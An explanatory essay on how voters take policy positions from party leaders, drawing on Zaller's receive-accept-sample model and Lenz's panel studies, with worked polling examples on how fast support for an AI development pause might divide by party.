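# How voters take positions from party leaders, and how fast opinion on pausing AI would divide by party

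## What it means for opinion to sort by party

Most Americans in both parties think that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Their leaders agree much less. President Trump, a Republican, opposes slowing AI down, while some prominent Democrats want the government to pause its development. When the leaders of two parties take opposite sides on an issue, many of their voters follow them, including some who began on the other side. The question is how far and how fast support for an AI pause would divide by party if the two leaderships took firm opposite sides.

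An AI pause is a government-imposed halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would impose one. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would stop until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and model reviews in place. General regulation, by contrast, lets development continue under conditions, such as tests that an AI program must pass.

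The 76% and the 54% above measure worry about speed, and support for a pause could well be lower in both parties. *Common Ground 2026* (Voice of the People, 2026), a set of surveys in competitive states and districts, found that large majorities of both parties favor a federal agency to regulate AI. But a pause carries a risk of falling behind other countries that an agency need not carry. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries.

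### Cues, gaps and sorting

Party elites are the politicians, officials and allied media figures whom the public identifies with a party, whether or not they are formal members. Sanders, for example, sits in the Senate as an independent, but he works with the Democrats there and has twice run for their presidential nomination, so most voters would presumably see him as speaking for that side. A party cue is any signal from which people learn where a party or its leader stands, such as a speech by Trump or a headline about a party-line vote. For a Republican voter, a speech by Trump is an in-party cue, and a speech by a leading Democrat is an out-party cue.

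Cue-taking means adopting a position because a trusted leader or party holds it, which is narrower than agreeing with one's party. For example, a Republican who already opposed a pause before hearing Trump oppose it has not taken a cue.

The party gap is the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it, in percentage points. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Opinion sorts by party when people's positions come to match their party more closely. Fiorina and Abrams (2008), in *Political Polarization in the American Public*, describe sorting as a rising correlation between policy views and party identification.

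Opinion can sort by party without any change in total support. If 60% of 500 Democrats and 60% of 500 Republicans favor a pause, it has 600 supporters among the 1,000. If 100 Democrats then come to favor a pause and 100 Republicans turn against it, support rises to 80% among Democrats and falls to 40% among Republicans. Only one person in five has changed sides, but a 40-point gap has opened between the parties. The total is still 600, so anyone who looked only at that number would miss that a pause has lost its majority among Republicans.

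If two parties are equal in size and there are no independents, support in each party differs from total support by half the gap between them. If total support for a pause stays at 60% and Republicans are the less supportive party, Republican support falls below 50% once the gap passes 20 points.

Opinion polarization, unlike sorting, is the movement of the public as a whole towards the extremes of an issue. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina illustrates the difference with an invented electorate of 300 people. The table gives his counts for each case, along with the party gap in the share of liberals calculated from them.

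| Case | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

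The party gap in the second row is the same as in the first, even though no moderates are left. In the third row, the gap is as wide as it can be with all the moderates still there. A wider party gap on AI would therefore be evidence of sorting, but it wouldn't show whether Americans as a whole had become more extreme. Pollsters have to ask how strongly people hold their views to find that out.

Fiorina, writing around 2016, argued that the American public had sorted without polarizing. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) contradict the second claim in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*. They set party labels aside because sorting alone can push the two parties' averages apart. Instead, they had an algorithm divide survey respondents into two groups by how similar their answers were on many issues, then measured how far apart the groups stood. Polarization rose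 between 1988 and 2024, mostly because the groups moved apart from 2008 to 2020. The University of Cambridge put the total rise at 64%. Young and colleagues also object to Fiorina's measure, the share of people who give a middling answer or none, because it would count a public in which everyone firmly agreed as polarized. That objection seems right, but sorting and polarization are still distinct. Sorting is the more pressing concern for the future of an AI pause, since it could end the agreement between the parties even if nobody's views became more extreme.

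Opinion can also move a long way with hardly any sorting. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares surveys from early spring and summer 2026. Opposition to new local data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers, rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, and the gap between the parties narrowed from 18 points to 15.

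### From leaders to voters

Fiorina considers it reasonably settled that the political class sorts by party first, without the public demanding it, and that people who follow politics notice and sort later. People who take little part in politics remain much less sorted than activists.

When party leaders take opposite sides on an issue and news outlets report it, some voters notice which side their own leaders are on. Some of those voters adopt that position, and the gap between the parties widens. The political scientist John Zaller built the best-known model of how people form opinions from elites' messages.

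Some voters never learn where their party's leaders stand, and some who do learn it keep their own view, so voters may divide much less than their leaders do. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of each party's voters favor a pause, that half of each party's voters learn their leaders' position, and that a third of those who learn it and disagree adopt it. Among Republicans, whose leaders oppose a pause in this example, supporters who learn this make up 30% of the party's voters. A third of them switch, so support falls to 50%. Among Democrats, whose leaders favor a pause, opponents who learn this make up only 20% of the party's voters. A third of them switch, so support rises to about 67%, leaving a gap of about 17 points between the parties.

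Total support has also fallen, from 60% to about 58%, even though voters in the two parties were equally attentive and equally willing to follow their leaders. This happened because more Republicans than Democrats disagreed with their own leaders at the start, so more Republicans could be converted. The same imbalance exists on any issue that starts with majority support in both parties. In the case where support moves to 80% and 40% and the total doesn't change, Democrats who disagree with their leaders have to convert at a higher rate than Republicans who disagree with theirs.

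In spring 2026, the political scientist Matt Levendusky thought that opinion on AI had so far sorted little by party, and said that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various policy areas better than Trump. More people answered "about the same" on AI regulation than on any other area. Even so, 73% of Democrats said "better", compared with 8% of Republicans. Many voters therefore already had a view about whom to trust with AI, though they may not have known much about where the parties stood on it.

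### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

A party gap depends on whom the pollster counts in each party, and a large part of the public identifies with neither. A record 45% of American adults called themselves independents in 2025, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026). Most of them say they lean toward one party when asked a follow-up question, and only 10% of adults lean toward neither. The Pew Research Center's 2026 figures, in Nadeem's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (2026), are similar: 29% Democrats and 19% who lean Democratic, 28% Republicans and 15% who lean Republican, and 10% with no lean or no answer.

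Pollsters usually count leaners with the party they lean toward, because their views are close to those of its declared supporters. Pew Research Center and the Annenberg center both do this as standard. The match is closer on the Democratic side. YouGov, another pollster, found that 92% of independents who lean Democratic strongly disapprove of Trump, the same share as among "strong Democrats". Among independents who lean Republican, 37% strongly approve of Trump, close to the 36% of "not very strong" Republicans and far below the 68% of strong ones. Pew also describes leaners as less engaged in politics, on average, than people who name a party right away. Both findings suggest that Republican leaners would follow a cue from Trump less readily than declared Republicans, and that a party gap measured with leaners included would open more slowly.

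Pollsters also find different numbers of leaners. Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, compared Pew's figures with those of the firm Verasight, which found 13% leaning Democratic, 10% leaning Republican and 16% with no lean. Two polls of the same public in the same week can therefore report different party gaps.

The figures for independents, a small group, are even less reliable. In the spring survey, 72% of independents said government has done too little to regulate AI, according to one Annenberg report. A later Annenberg report gives 61% for the same question in the same survey. The later report counts people who did not state a party as independents, which may explain the difference. Its figures for Democrats and Republicans match those in the earlier report.

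People also change party, sometimes in large numbers, and this can widen a gap on its own. Gallup had the Republicans four points ahead in party affiliation at the end of 2024, counting independents who lean toward a party, and the Democrats eight points ahead a year later. In the earlier example, 60% of the 500 Democrats and 60% of the 500 Republicans favor a pause. If 100 Democrats who oppose it become Republicans, and 100 Republicans who favor it become Democrats, the result is again 80% and 40%, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Separating this from cue-taking requires a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, because ordinary polls draw a fresh sample each time.

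### How large a change a poll can show

A poll's published margin of error applies to the whole sample. The margins for Democrats alone or Republicans alone are wider, so the pollsters' association AAPOR, in *Measuring Sub-Group Preferences* (2022), asks journalists to state how many people a subgroup contains. According to Pew Research Center, a simple random sample of 1,067 people has a margin of 3 points, and a subgroup of 160 within it has a margin of 8.

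The usual margin of error at 95% confidence for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 500 people in a party and opinion split nearly evenly, the margin is about 4 points. The party gap is the difference between two such shares, and Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, warns that such a difference has its own margin. For two separate groups, that margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 6 points here. A change in the party gap from one poll to the next involves four shares, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 9 points.

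Real surveys are less precise than simple random samples of the same size, because pollsters weight some respondents more than others to make the sample resemble the country. The design effect measures this loss of precision. It was 1.67 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, which makes every margin of error about 1.3 times as wide.

| Estimate, with 500 people in each party | Simple random samples | Design effect of 1.67 |
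|---|---|---|
| Share within one party | ±4.4 points | ±5.7 points |
| Party gap in one poll | ±6.2 points | ±8.0 points |
| Change in the gap between two polls | ±8.8 points | ±11.3 points |

In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said in spring 2026 that government had done too little to regulate AI. By summer the shares were 80% and 58%, so the gap had fallen from 24 points to 22. The summer sample had 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, and the spring numbers were slightly different. If the two surveys are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the change in the gap is roughly 10 points, so a 2-point fall is no evidence that the parties were moving closer together.

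The two samples overlapped, with 1,241 people answering both times, which allows a more precise estimate of the change. The Annenberg center compared the full samples and found that opposition to local data centers rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Among the people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a narrower interval from 9.0 to 16.1.

Any two decent polls would clearly show a jump from 60 percent in both parties to 80 percent in one and 40 percent in the other, and they would probably show the 17-point gap in the made-up example. But two polls that seemed to show an initial 5-point shift in the weeks after a leader's speech would prove very little. Averaging four polls before the speech and four after would halve the margin of error on the change, to between 4 and 6 points, if all eight asked the same question and sorted people into parties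 the same way.

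## How a split among leaders reaches voters: Zaller's receive-accept-sample model

Voters differ a good deal in how likely they are to hear their leaders and how willing they are to follow them, though the made-up example above treated them as all alike. John Zaller's model, which he set out in 1992 in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, makes both depend on how closely a person follows politics. He named the model after its three steps. People receive political messages, accept some of them, and answer survey questions from a sample of what they have accepted.

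### Receiving, accepting and sampling

A message here is anything that pushes people toward one side of an issue, such as a speech or a news story. To receive a message, a person has to come across it and understand it. The book's "reception axiom", quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, is that people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to do both. Zaller's general measure of engagement is political awareness, which is how much political news a person takes in and understands. Researchers usually measure it with factual questions.

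Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, checked this step in Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought over a free-trade agreement with the United States. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew which parties wanted closer ties with the United States, compared with only 30% of the least aware third, even though the issue dominated the campaign.

People who receive a message may still reject it. They tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, which are stable leanings such as party loyalty or ideology, but they can do so only if they notice the conflict. Under the book's "resistance axiom", which Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model* reproduces, noticing it takes contextual information, and a party cue often provides that information. Suppose a Republican hears that companies are building AI systems faster than anyone can test them. If she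 knows nothing else, she may well agree. If she also knows that Sanders makes this argument and Trump rejects it, she has a reason to discount it. People who ignore politics therefore hear few messages but have little ability to resist the ones they hear.

Zaller takes predispositions as given in the short run. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of the book, what leaders say probably also shapes predispositions over the long run.

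Each message a person accepts leaves behind a consideration, Zaller's term for any reason to favor one side of an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides. In Zaller and Feldman's (1992) account, someone asked a survey question recalls some of these considerations, especially ones that recent events or the questionnaire have made prominent, and answers from those. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of a man who wants government services but hates paying for them. Near the tax deadline he might tell a pollster to cut services, then say the opposite a few months later, after a news report about teacher layoffs.

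People's survey answers are often unsteady. The National Election Studies asked the same people about government services in 1990 and again in 1992, using a seven-point scale. Only 22% chose the same point both times, and another 32% stayed in roughly the same part of the scale. About 17% gave clearly different positions, and 28% had no opinion in at least one of the interviews. Some of this instability arises because it is hard to turn a feeling into a number. But better-informed people gave much steadier answers, which Zaller takes as a sign that many of the others were truly ambivalent.

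In this model, a person's opinion changes when the balance of considerations in their mind changes, as Zaller explains in the chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992). A speech by Trump against a pause wouldn't have to convert anyone to have an effect, because it would add a reason against a pause to the considerations his supporters draw on when asked their opinion.

### The formulas

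Let *W* stand for a person's political awareness, with 0 for low, 1 for middle and 2 for high. Zaller uses logistic functions, S-shaped curves that stay between 0 and 1, for the chances of receiving and accepting a message. In simplified form, the chance *R* that a person receives a given message is:

*R* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₀ + *a*₁*W*)))

Here exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The constant *a*₀ is higher for messages with heavy news coverage, and *a*₁ is the strength of the link between awareness and reception. The chance *A* that a person accepts a message after receiving it is:

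*A* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ − *b*₁*WD*)))

*D* is 1 if the message clashes with the person's predispositions and 0 if it doesn't. The constant *b*₀ measures how persuasive the message is to someone who sees no clash, and *b*₁ measures how much awareness adds to resistance when the message clashes. Because the model multiplies *W* by *D*, a clash makes no difference to someone with zero awareness.

A message adds a consideration only if the person both receives and accepts it, so the chance that it does is *R* × *A*. *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion* (Enns 2007) gives the same product as Zaller's formula for opinion change. If a person holds *F* considerations for a pause and *O* against it, the chance that they answer in favor is *F* / (*F* + *O*). Wikisum's *Zaller*, graduate students' notes on Zaller's book, has this formula with liberal and conservative considerations in place of *F*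 and *O*.

### When leaders agree and when they split

If the leaders of both parties favor a pause, their message doesn't conflict with anyone's party loyalty, so *D* is 0 for everyone and *A* is the same at every level of awareness. *R* still rises with awareness, so *R* × *A* does too. Support for a pause then grows most among the most aware people in both parties, which Zaller calls the mainstream pattern.

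Zaller's chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992) opens with President Nixon, a Republican, surprising the country in 1971 by announcing controls on wages and prices. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Support for controls among Republican activists rose almost overnight from 37% to 82%, while Democratic activists, who mostly favored controls already, hardly moved. Support in the public as a whole rose by about 10 points over the following weeks. The larger, faster shift among Republican activists than in the public fits the model, since activists follow politics closely. But activists are also unusually loyal to their party, so awareness may not explain all of the difference.

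If Trump opposes a pause and a Democratic leader supports one, Trump's message has a *D* of 0 for Republicans and the Democratic leader's has a *D* of 1. More aware Republicans absorb more of Trump's message. They also hear more of the Democratic leader's message, but they reject a larger share of what they hear. Democrats respond to the two messages in the opposite way, so the most aware members of the two parties end up furthest apart. Zaller calls this the polarization pattern, although in the terms defined earlier it is a kind of sorting.

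The federal budget deficit is a good example because it is much the same problem whoever is president. In 2007, under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important, but by 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years the gap between the parties was largest among the best-informed people, according to data that the political scientist Michael Tesler supplied for Zaller's 2012 essay.

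Well-informed people's opinions on largely unrelated issues also tend to go together. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in 2008, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. Zaller thinks most of these people took the combination from their parties, because he doubts that so many would have reached it through their own separate reasoning.

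### Republicans who hear both sides

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the reception chances of 10% and 90%, which come from one of Zaller's own illustrations. Every Republican voter starts with six considerations for a pause and four against, so each has a 60% chance of telling a pollster that they favor a pause. Democratic leaders then send out ten messages for a pause, and Republican leaders send out ten against it. The constants are *a*₀ = −2.2, *a*₁ = 2.2, *b*₀ = 1.4 and *b*₁ = 1.4.

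| Awareness | Chance of receiving each message | Chance of accepting one for a pause | Chance of accepting one against | Considerations for, afterwards | Considerations against, afterwards | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 80% | 6.8 | 4.8 | 59% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 80% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 52% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 80% | 7.8 | 11.2 | 41% |

Highly aware Republicans receive nine messages from each side and accept, on average, 7.2 of those against a pause and 1.8 of those for it. Republicans of middle awareness receive five from each side but accept 2.5 of the Democrats' messages for a pause, more than either of the other groups. They follow the news enough to hear the other party but not enough to reject most of what it says.

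If Democrats start at the same level of support, they end at 59% among the least aware, 61% in the middle and 69% among the most aware. The party gaps at those levels are zero, 9 and 28 points. If each level has the same number of voters, the overall gap is about 12 points.

More messages widen the gap, but with diminishing returns. If each side sends a hundred messages instead of ten, the overall gap only doubles, to about 25 points. With these constants it cannot exceed 28 points, because the least aware third accepts whatever reaches it from either side. These figures weight old and new considerations equally, but in Zaller's model recent ones come to mind more easily, so a poll taken just after a burst of speeches could show a larger shift that later fades.

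The result depends heavily on how many messages each side sends. With thirty messages for a pause and ten against, support rises to 64% among the least aware Republicans and 63% among those in the middle, but falls to 50% among the most aware. If leaders of both parties favored a pause and only their ten messages went out, support in both parties would end at 63% among the least aware, 71% among those in the middle and 77% among the most aware, which is the mainstream pattern.

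### Vietnam

Zaller's main evidence for the two-sided version of the model comes from the Vietnam War. Leaders of both parties backed military action in 1964. The Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized President Johnson to use force, by 88 votes to 2, and nobody in the House voted against it. Zaller treats support for the war that year as a mainstream norm, though even among Republicans support seems to have reached no more than about 80%.

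An antiwar message then emerged, at first much quieter than the message in favor. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. This is the same crossover as in the thirty-message example, with liberals in place of Republicans. Zaller considers such crossovers better evidence for his model than a steady drift apart. If well-informed liberals and conservatives had simply moved away from each other, they might have been thinking the war through for themselves. Independent thought less easily explains why two groups of liberals would move in opposite directions, as they would if they were hearing a loud message for the war and a quiet one against it.

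According to *Lessons of Vietnam*, news coverage of the war was mostly favorable until the Tet Offensive of early 1968, so the pro-war message remained more prominent than the antiwar message for some years. As the antiwar message grew more prominent, moderately aware people on both sides stopped supporting the war. The least aware were slow both to support the war and to turn against it.

There is less evidence for the model than its fame might suggest. Zaller had surveys from only four points in time, two years apart, and he fully applied the two-message model only in this case. He also found similar crossovers in the 1984 Democratic presidential primaries and in congressional elections.

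Enns challenged the timing with far more data. Gallup asked 41 times between 1965 and 1975 whether people approved of the president's handling of Vietnam. Approval among people with only an elementary education moved almost in step with approval among people who had been to college, with a correlation of 0.87. In monthly data from 1966 and 1967, people with less than an eighth-grade education also seemed to respond within the month to changes in the balance of good and bad war news.

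Enns explains this by the ratio of liberal to conservative messages that people receive. Suppose the news contains twenty liberal messages and ten conservative ones. Someone who hears a tenth of them and someone who hears nine-tenths both get a mix that is two-thirds liberal, so how many they hear makes little difference to the direction of their opinions. This explanation is right but incomplete, because people who already hold many considerations need more than a couple of new messages to shift the balance, and the most aware still reject more of the messages that clash with their party.

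Enns also relied on a different question from Zaller's. People could disapprove of Johnson's handling of the war because they wanted a bigger war or because they wanted none. Two groups' opinions can also move together, and so correlate highly, while staying far apart. Still, the Gallup data are evidence against the idea that inattentive people lag by as much as two years. News about AI could reach them much sooner.

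### Whether awareness matters as much as Zaller thought

Dobrzynska and Blais's study of Canada's free-trade election also fits Zaller's model poorly. Among voters who knew where the parties stood, predispositions shaped views of the free-trade agreement about equally at every level of awareness. For those predisposed against the agreement, the estimated chance of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points among the least aware and 55 among the most aware, whereas Zaller's model implies a larger fall among the most aware.

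This damages Zaller's model less than it seems to, because voters who know where the parties stand already have the contextual information they need to resist a message, whatever their score on a general test of political knowledge. Zaller may have been right about why people resist but wrong to use general political awareness to measure whether they know the parties' positions on a particular issue.

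The ceiling in the worked example is 28 points because the least aware voters never learn which message comes from which party, and those in the middle only partly learn it. If all voters knew this and resisted the other party's messages as firmly as the most aware do, the ceiling would rise to 60 points. A long, well-publicized fight over pausing AI could teach many of them which message comes from which party.

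In *Tests of the one-message model*, another chapter of the 1992 book, Zaller allows for differences in how intense a message is and how familiar the issue is. Dobrzynska and Blais warn that this flexibility could let researchers explain almost any result afterwards by deciding that a campaign was more or less intense than it had seemed. In *How many parameters to model states of mind?*, Kułakowski, Gronek and Dydejczyk (2013) criticize the model more strongly, regarding it as little more than a translation of survey data into coefficients. They note that a model with ten parameters, each with three possible values, already has almost 60,000 combinations to check.

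Zaller concedes part of this. He wrote in 2012 that, with a single survey, the model can fit many different patterns and so explains very little. He thinks it can be properly tested only when opinion or messages change over time, as they did during the Vietnam War. Diermeier and Schnabel (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion*, have since built a mathematical theory on the book that reproduces several of its results. This shows that the ideas are consistent with one another, but it doesn't establish what the parameters would be for a new issue like AI.

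Other critics argue that awareness only seems important because survey answers contain so much random error. When the political scientist Paul Goren corrected for this error, he found that poorly informed people connected their values to their policy views about as well as the best informed. Zaller replies that the correction removes too much. If inattentive people give unsteady answers because they are ambivalent, a researcher who treats all of the unsteadiness as error assumes that the ambivalence doesn't exist.

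### What Zaller took back

The journal *Critical Review* devoted an issue to the book around its twentieth anniversary, and Zaller's 2012 essay was his reply to the contributors. He keeps the model but no longer implies that it covers most of public opinion. It explains the positions people give in surveys on issues where leaders have taken sides, and Gabriel Lenz's panel studies had persuaded him that voters may repeat such positions without basing their votes on them.

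Zaller now gives more weight to latent opinion, the political scientist V. O. Key's term for views that polls may miss but that could decide a later election. President Kennedy privately expected to fail in Vietnam but believed voters would throw him out if he let it fall to the communists, so he never tried to persuade them to accept that outcome. The Iraq War is a similar case. In September 2002, Gallup found 79% support for an invasion if other countries took part and only 38% if the United States had to invade alone. Several leading Democrats who wanted to wait for the United Nations still voted to let Bush go ahead without it. Zaller thinks they expected voters to punish them for seeming weak once Republicans attacked them, whatever the polls showed.

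Both cases point to a bias in the evidence on cues. Leaders tend to speak up where they expect people to follow and to stay quiet where they don't. Researchers can observe only the cues that leaders gave, so they tend to overestimate how far a cue can move opinion. Trump may therefore have less power to move his own voters on a pause than the evidence suggests, as more than half of them already think AI is developing too fast. But latent opinion could also help him, because fear of falling behind China might matter more in a campaign than in a poll about the speed of AI.

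The essay also abandons the "Parable of Purple Land", the book's story about where party positions come from. In Purple Land, experts with different political leanings study each new problem, test their ideas in open debate and pass their conclusions to politicians and the public. Zaller now says real parties seldom work this way. Expert evidence had little to do with how the parties divided on abortion. Feminists and religious conservatives fought their way into coalitions that at first did not share their concerns, and the parties then offered voters a clear choice. The parties' positions on an AI pause may likewise depend more on which organized groups gain influence over nominations than on what AI researchers conclude.

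Journalists have a small part in the model, mostly carrying politicians' messages. In practice they also choose which facts to report and how to interpret them, and a story can persuade people without any party cue. Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus argued in the same issue that skeptical reporting before the Iraq War turned many Democrats, and some Republicans, against it. Zaller agrees that news could act as a third source of messages beside the two parties, but he doubts that it is a strong one, because most Republicans still supported the war in 2003 and 2004, after it had become clear that the case for it was factually wrong. That is good evidence about news that arrives after people have taken sides, but weaker evidence about an issue on which many people haven't. News of a serious AI accident might still persuade Republicans whom Democrats couldn't persuade.

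Cindy Kam raised the psychological objection that engaged people can argue back against a message instead of just checking which party it comes from. Zaller accepts that they can but questions how often they do. Some well-informed Republicans break with their party even on taxes, but far more follow it.

In *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, Hochschild (2012) examines cases in which opinion leaders largely agreed. Americans benefited from following official warnings about smoking, and cigarette consumption per adult fell from 4,345 a year in 1963 to just under 1,700 in 2006. They also followed their leaders into Vietnam and Iraq, which she counts as mistakes. On global warming, many rejected a scientific consensus they should have accepted. By the same reasoning, if Republicans turned against an AI pause because Trump opposed it, or Democrats came to favor one because Sanders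 did, neither shift would be evidence about whether a pause was wise.

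## Whether voters change their opinion or their party: Lenz's panel tests

If 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans came to favor an AI pause, voters might have followed their leaders, or people who already cared about AI might have moved to the party that agreed with them. A single survey can't show which happened, because both would leave voters agreeing with their party.

In *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz (2012) uses surveys from several countries to examine whether voters choose politicians who share their views or adopt the views of politicians they already support. Lenz introduces the problem with the 1948 presidential election. Congress had recently passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted union organizing; President Truman, a Democrat, opposed it, and his Republican opponent, Thomas Dewey, supported it. In a survey that October, about 60% of people who thought unions were doing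 a fine job intended to vote for Truman, and less than 30% of those who thought the country would be better off without unions did. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues, who ran the survey, concluded that Truman had won by drawing attention back to economic issues on which voters agreed with him. But the figures would look the same if people had liked Truman because the economy was growing and had then adopted his view of unions.

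### Interviewing the same people twice

To solve this problem, Lenz uses panel surveys in which a policy issue became prominent between two interviews. The first interview records what people think of the policy and which candidate they prefer. Both interviews include questions about where the candidates stand, so he can identify people who learned the candidates' positions between the two. He then checks whether those people switched candidates to fit their earlier opinion of the policy or changed their opinion to fit the candidate they already preferred.

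Suppose 400 voters are choosing between Smith, who favors an AI pause, and Jones, who opposes it. At the first interview nobody knows the candidates' positions, and opinion on a pause is unrelated to the vote, with 100 people in each combination of opinion and candidate. Everyone then learns where the candidates stand, and half of the 200 people who disagree with their candidate resolve the conflict. These 100 people switch candidates if voters lead, or change their minds about a pause if voters follow.

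| Measure | First interview | Second interview, if voters lead | Second interview, if voters follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's share among people who favor a pause at the time | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Smith's share among people who favored a pause at the first interview | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Support for a pause among people who backed Smith at the first interview | 50% | 50% | 75% |

A single poll taken after the campaign would find that 75% of pause supporters were voting for Smith, whether people had changed their opinion or their vote. A researcher would need the same people's earlier answers to tell which had happened.

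Unsteady survey answers make it harder to detect voters who lead. If 40% of the first answers about a pause were no better than coin flips, a fifth of the people who said they favored a pause would really have opposed it. If voters led, Smith's share among those who had said they favored a pause would then rise to 65% instead of 75%. A large enough panel would still detect that change.

In real surveys, where votes and opinions partly match from the start, unsteady answers can also look like voters following their party. A voter who gives a careless answer at the first interview will often give one closer to her party's position at the second, because that was her view all along. This is one reason to separate voters who learned where the candidates stood from those who didn't. Carelessness should affect both groups, whereas following should appear mainly among those who learned.

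### Social Security and other cases

Before Lenz, many researchers used priming to explain why votes and opinions match more closely as a campaign goes on. Priming happens when attention to an issue makes people give it more weight in judging politicians. Voters keep their opinions and change which politicians they support, so priming is a way for voters to lead. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) reanalyzed four cases that earlier studies had attributed to priming.

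One was the 2000 election between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Bush wanted to let workers invest some of the money they paid into Social Security, the federal pension program, in the stock market, and Gore opposed this. Both took their positions at the summer conventions but advertised little on the issue until Gore attacked the plan in the first debate. Across the four cases, Lenz found that some people learned from the publicity where the candidates or parties stood, and often then adopted the position of the side they already preferred. He found little evidence of priming, which in 2000 would have meant that Gore won over people who disliked the plan. Either process could make votes match opinions more closely.

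The book extends the test to more elections. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a summary from Lenz's university, lists panels from the US elections of 1948, 1976, 2000, 2004 and 2008, and from British and Dutch elections. Voters rarely switched to a politician who agreed with them, even when an issue had just become prominent, the politicians had taken clear, different positions, and voters knew those positions. It is therefore hard to argue that voters would have chosen politicians by policy if they had only had the opportunity.

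One chapter covers the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which happened less than four weeks before a Dutch election. The accident is a useful test because no politician chose its timing for political gain. Another chapter covers defense and President Carter's 1980 re-election campaign. This is probably a weaker test of whether voters change party to match their opinions, because by 1980 most leading Democrats also supported more defense spending, so voters who wanted it had less reason to leave the party.

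### Learning where the parties stand

To follow a leader on an issue, voters need some idea of the leader's position, and many lack it even on old issues. In a 2012 election poll described in Lenz's YouGov article *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012), only about 60% of respondents knew that Obama and the Democrats were more in favor of legal abortion than Mitt Romney and the Republicans. In the book's panels, the share who correctly identified the parties' positions in both interviews did not pass 50% on any issue. The second measure is stricter, since someone who guesses right once will often guess wrong the next time.

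The abortion poll also suggests what people do after they learn where the parties stand. Among respondents who thought abortion should always be legal, 74% approved of how Obama was handling the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal. The two issues have little to do with each other, and the pattern appeared only among people who knew where the parties stood on abortion. Lenz argues that such a large difference can only come from people changing their views to match their vote.

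That is too strong, because people who know the parties' positions also follow politics more closely and may have more consistent views for that reason. The question about Afghanistan also measured opinion of Obama as much as opinion of a policy. The panels are better evidence, but even in them a voter can appear to have learned a candidate's position when she hasn't. Suppose she turns against a pause for her own reasons and assumes that her favorite candidate agrees with her. If he does, she will answer the knowledge question correctly, and a researcher may conclude that she learned his position and followed it.

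Another set of panels also points to learning. The online appendix to Matt Levendusky's book *The Partisan Sort* (2009) reports that people who recognized differences between the two parties' leaders were more likely to be sorted at a later interview, after allowing for whether they had been sorted before. In the 1992–96 data, the estimate for recognizing these differences was more than five times its standard error. The estimate for general political knowledge was less than twice its standard error, too little to rule out chance. In the 2000–02 data, both kinds of knowledge mattered. These results support the suspicion, raised by the Canadian free-trade study, that Zaller's general measure of awareness is only a rough guide to whether someone knows where the parties stand on one issue.

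Voters seem to notice when leaders move apart. Levendusky found a correlation of 0.89 between the distance separating the parties in the House of Representatives and the share of the public who saw important differences between them. Both rose over the same decades, and any two rising trends will correlate, so the figure probably overstates how closely the public followed the parties' divergence.

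For a new issue such as an AI pause, a small party gap today is weak evidence of a small gap later, because voters who don't know where their leaders stand can't yet follow them. In the earlier hypothetical example, the party gap is a third of the share of voters who have learned their leaders' position, so it is about 7 points when 20% know it, 17 when 50% do, and 27 when 80% do. News coverage could therefore widen the gap for months after the leaders had taken their positions, even if nobody became more loyal to them.

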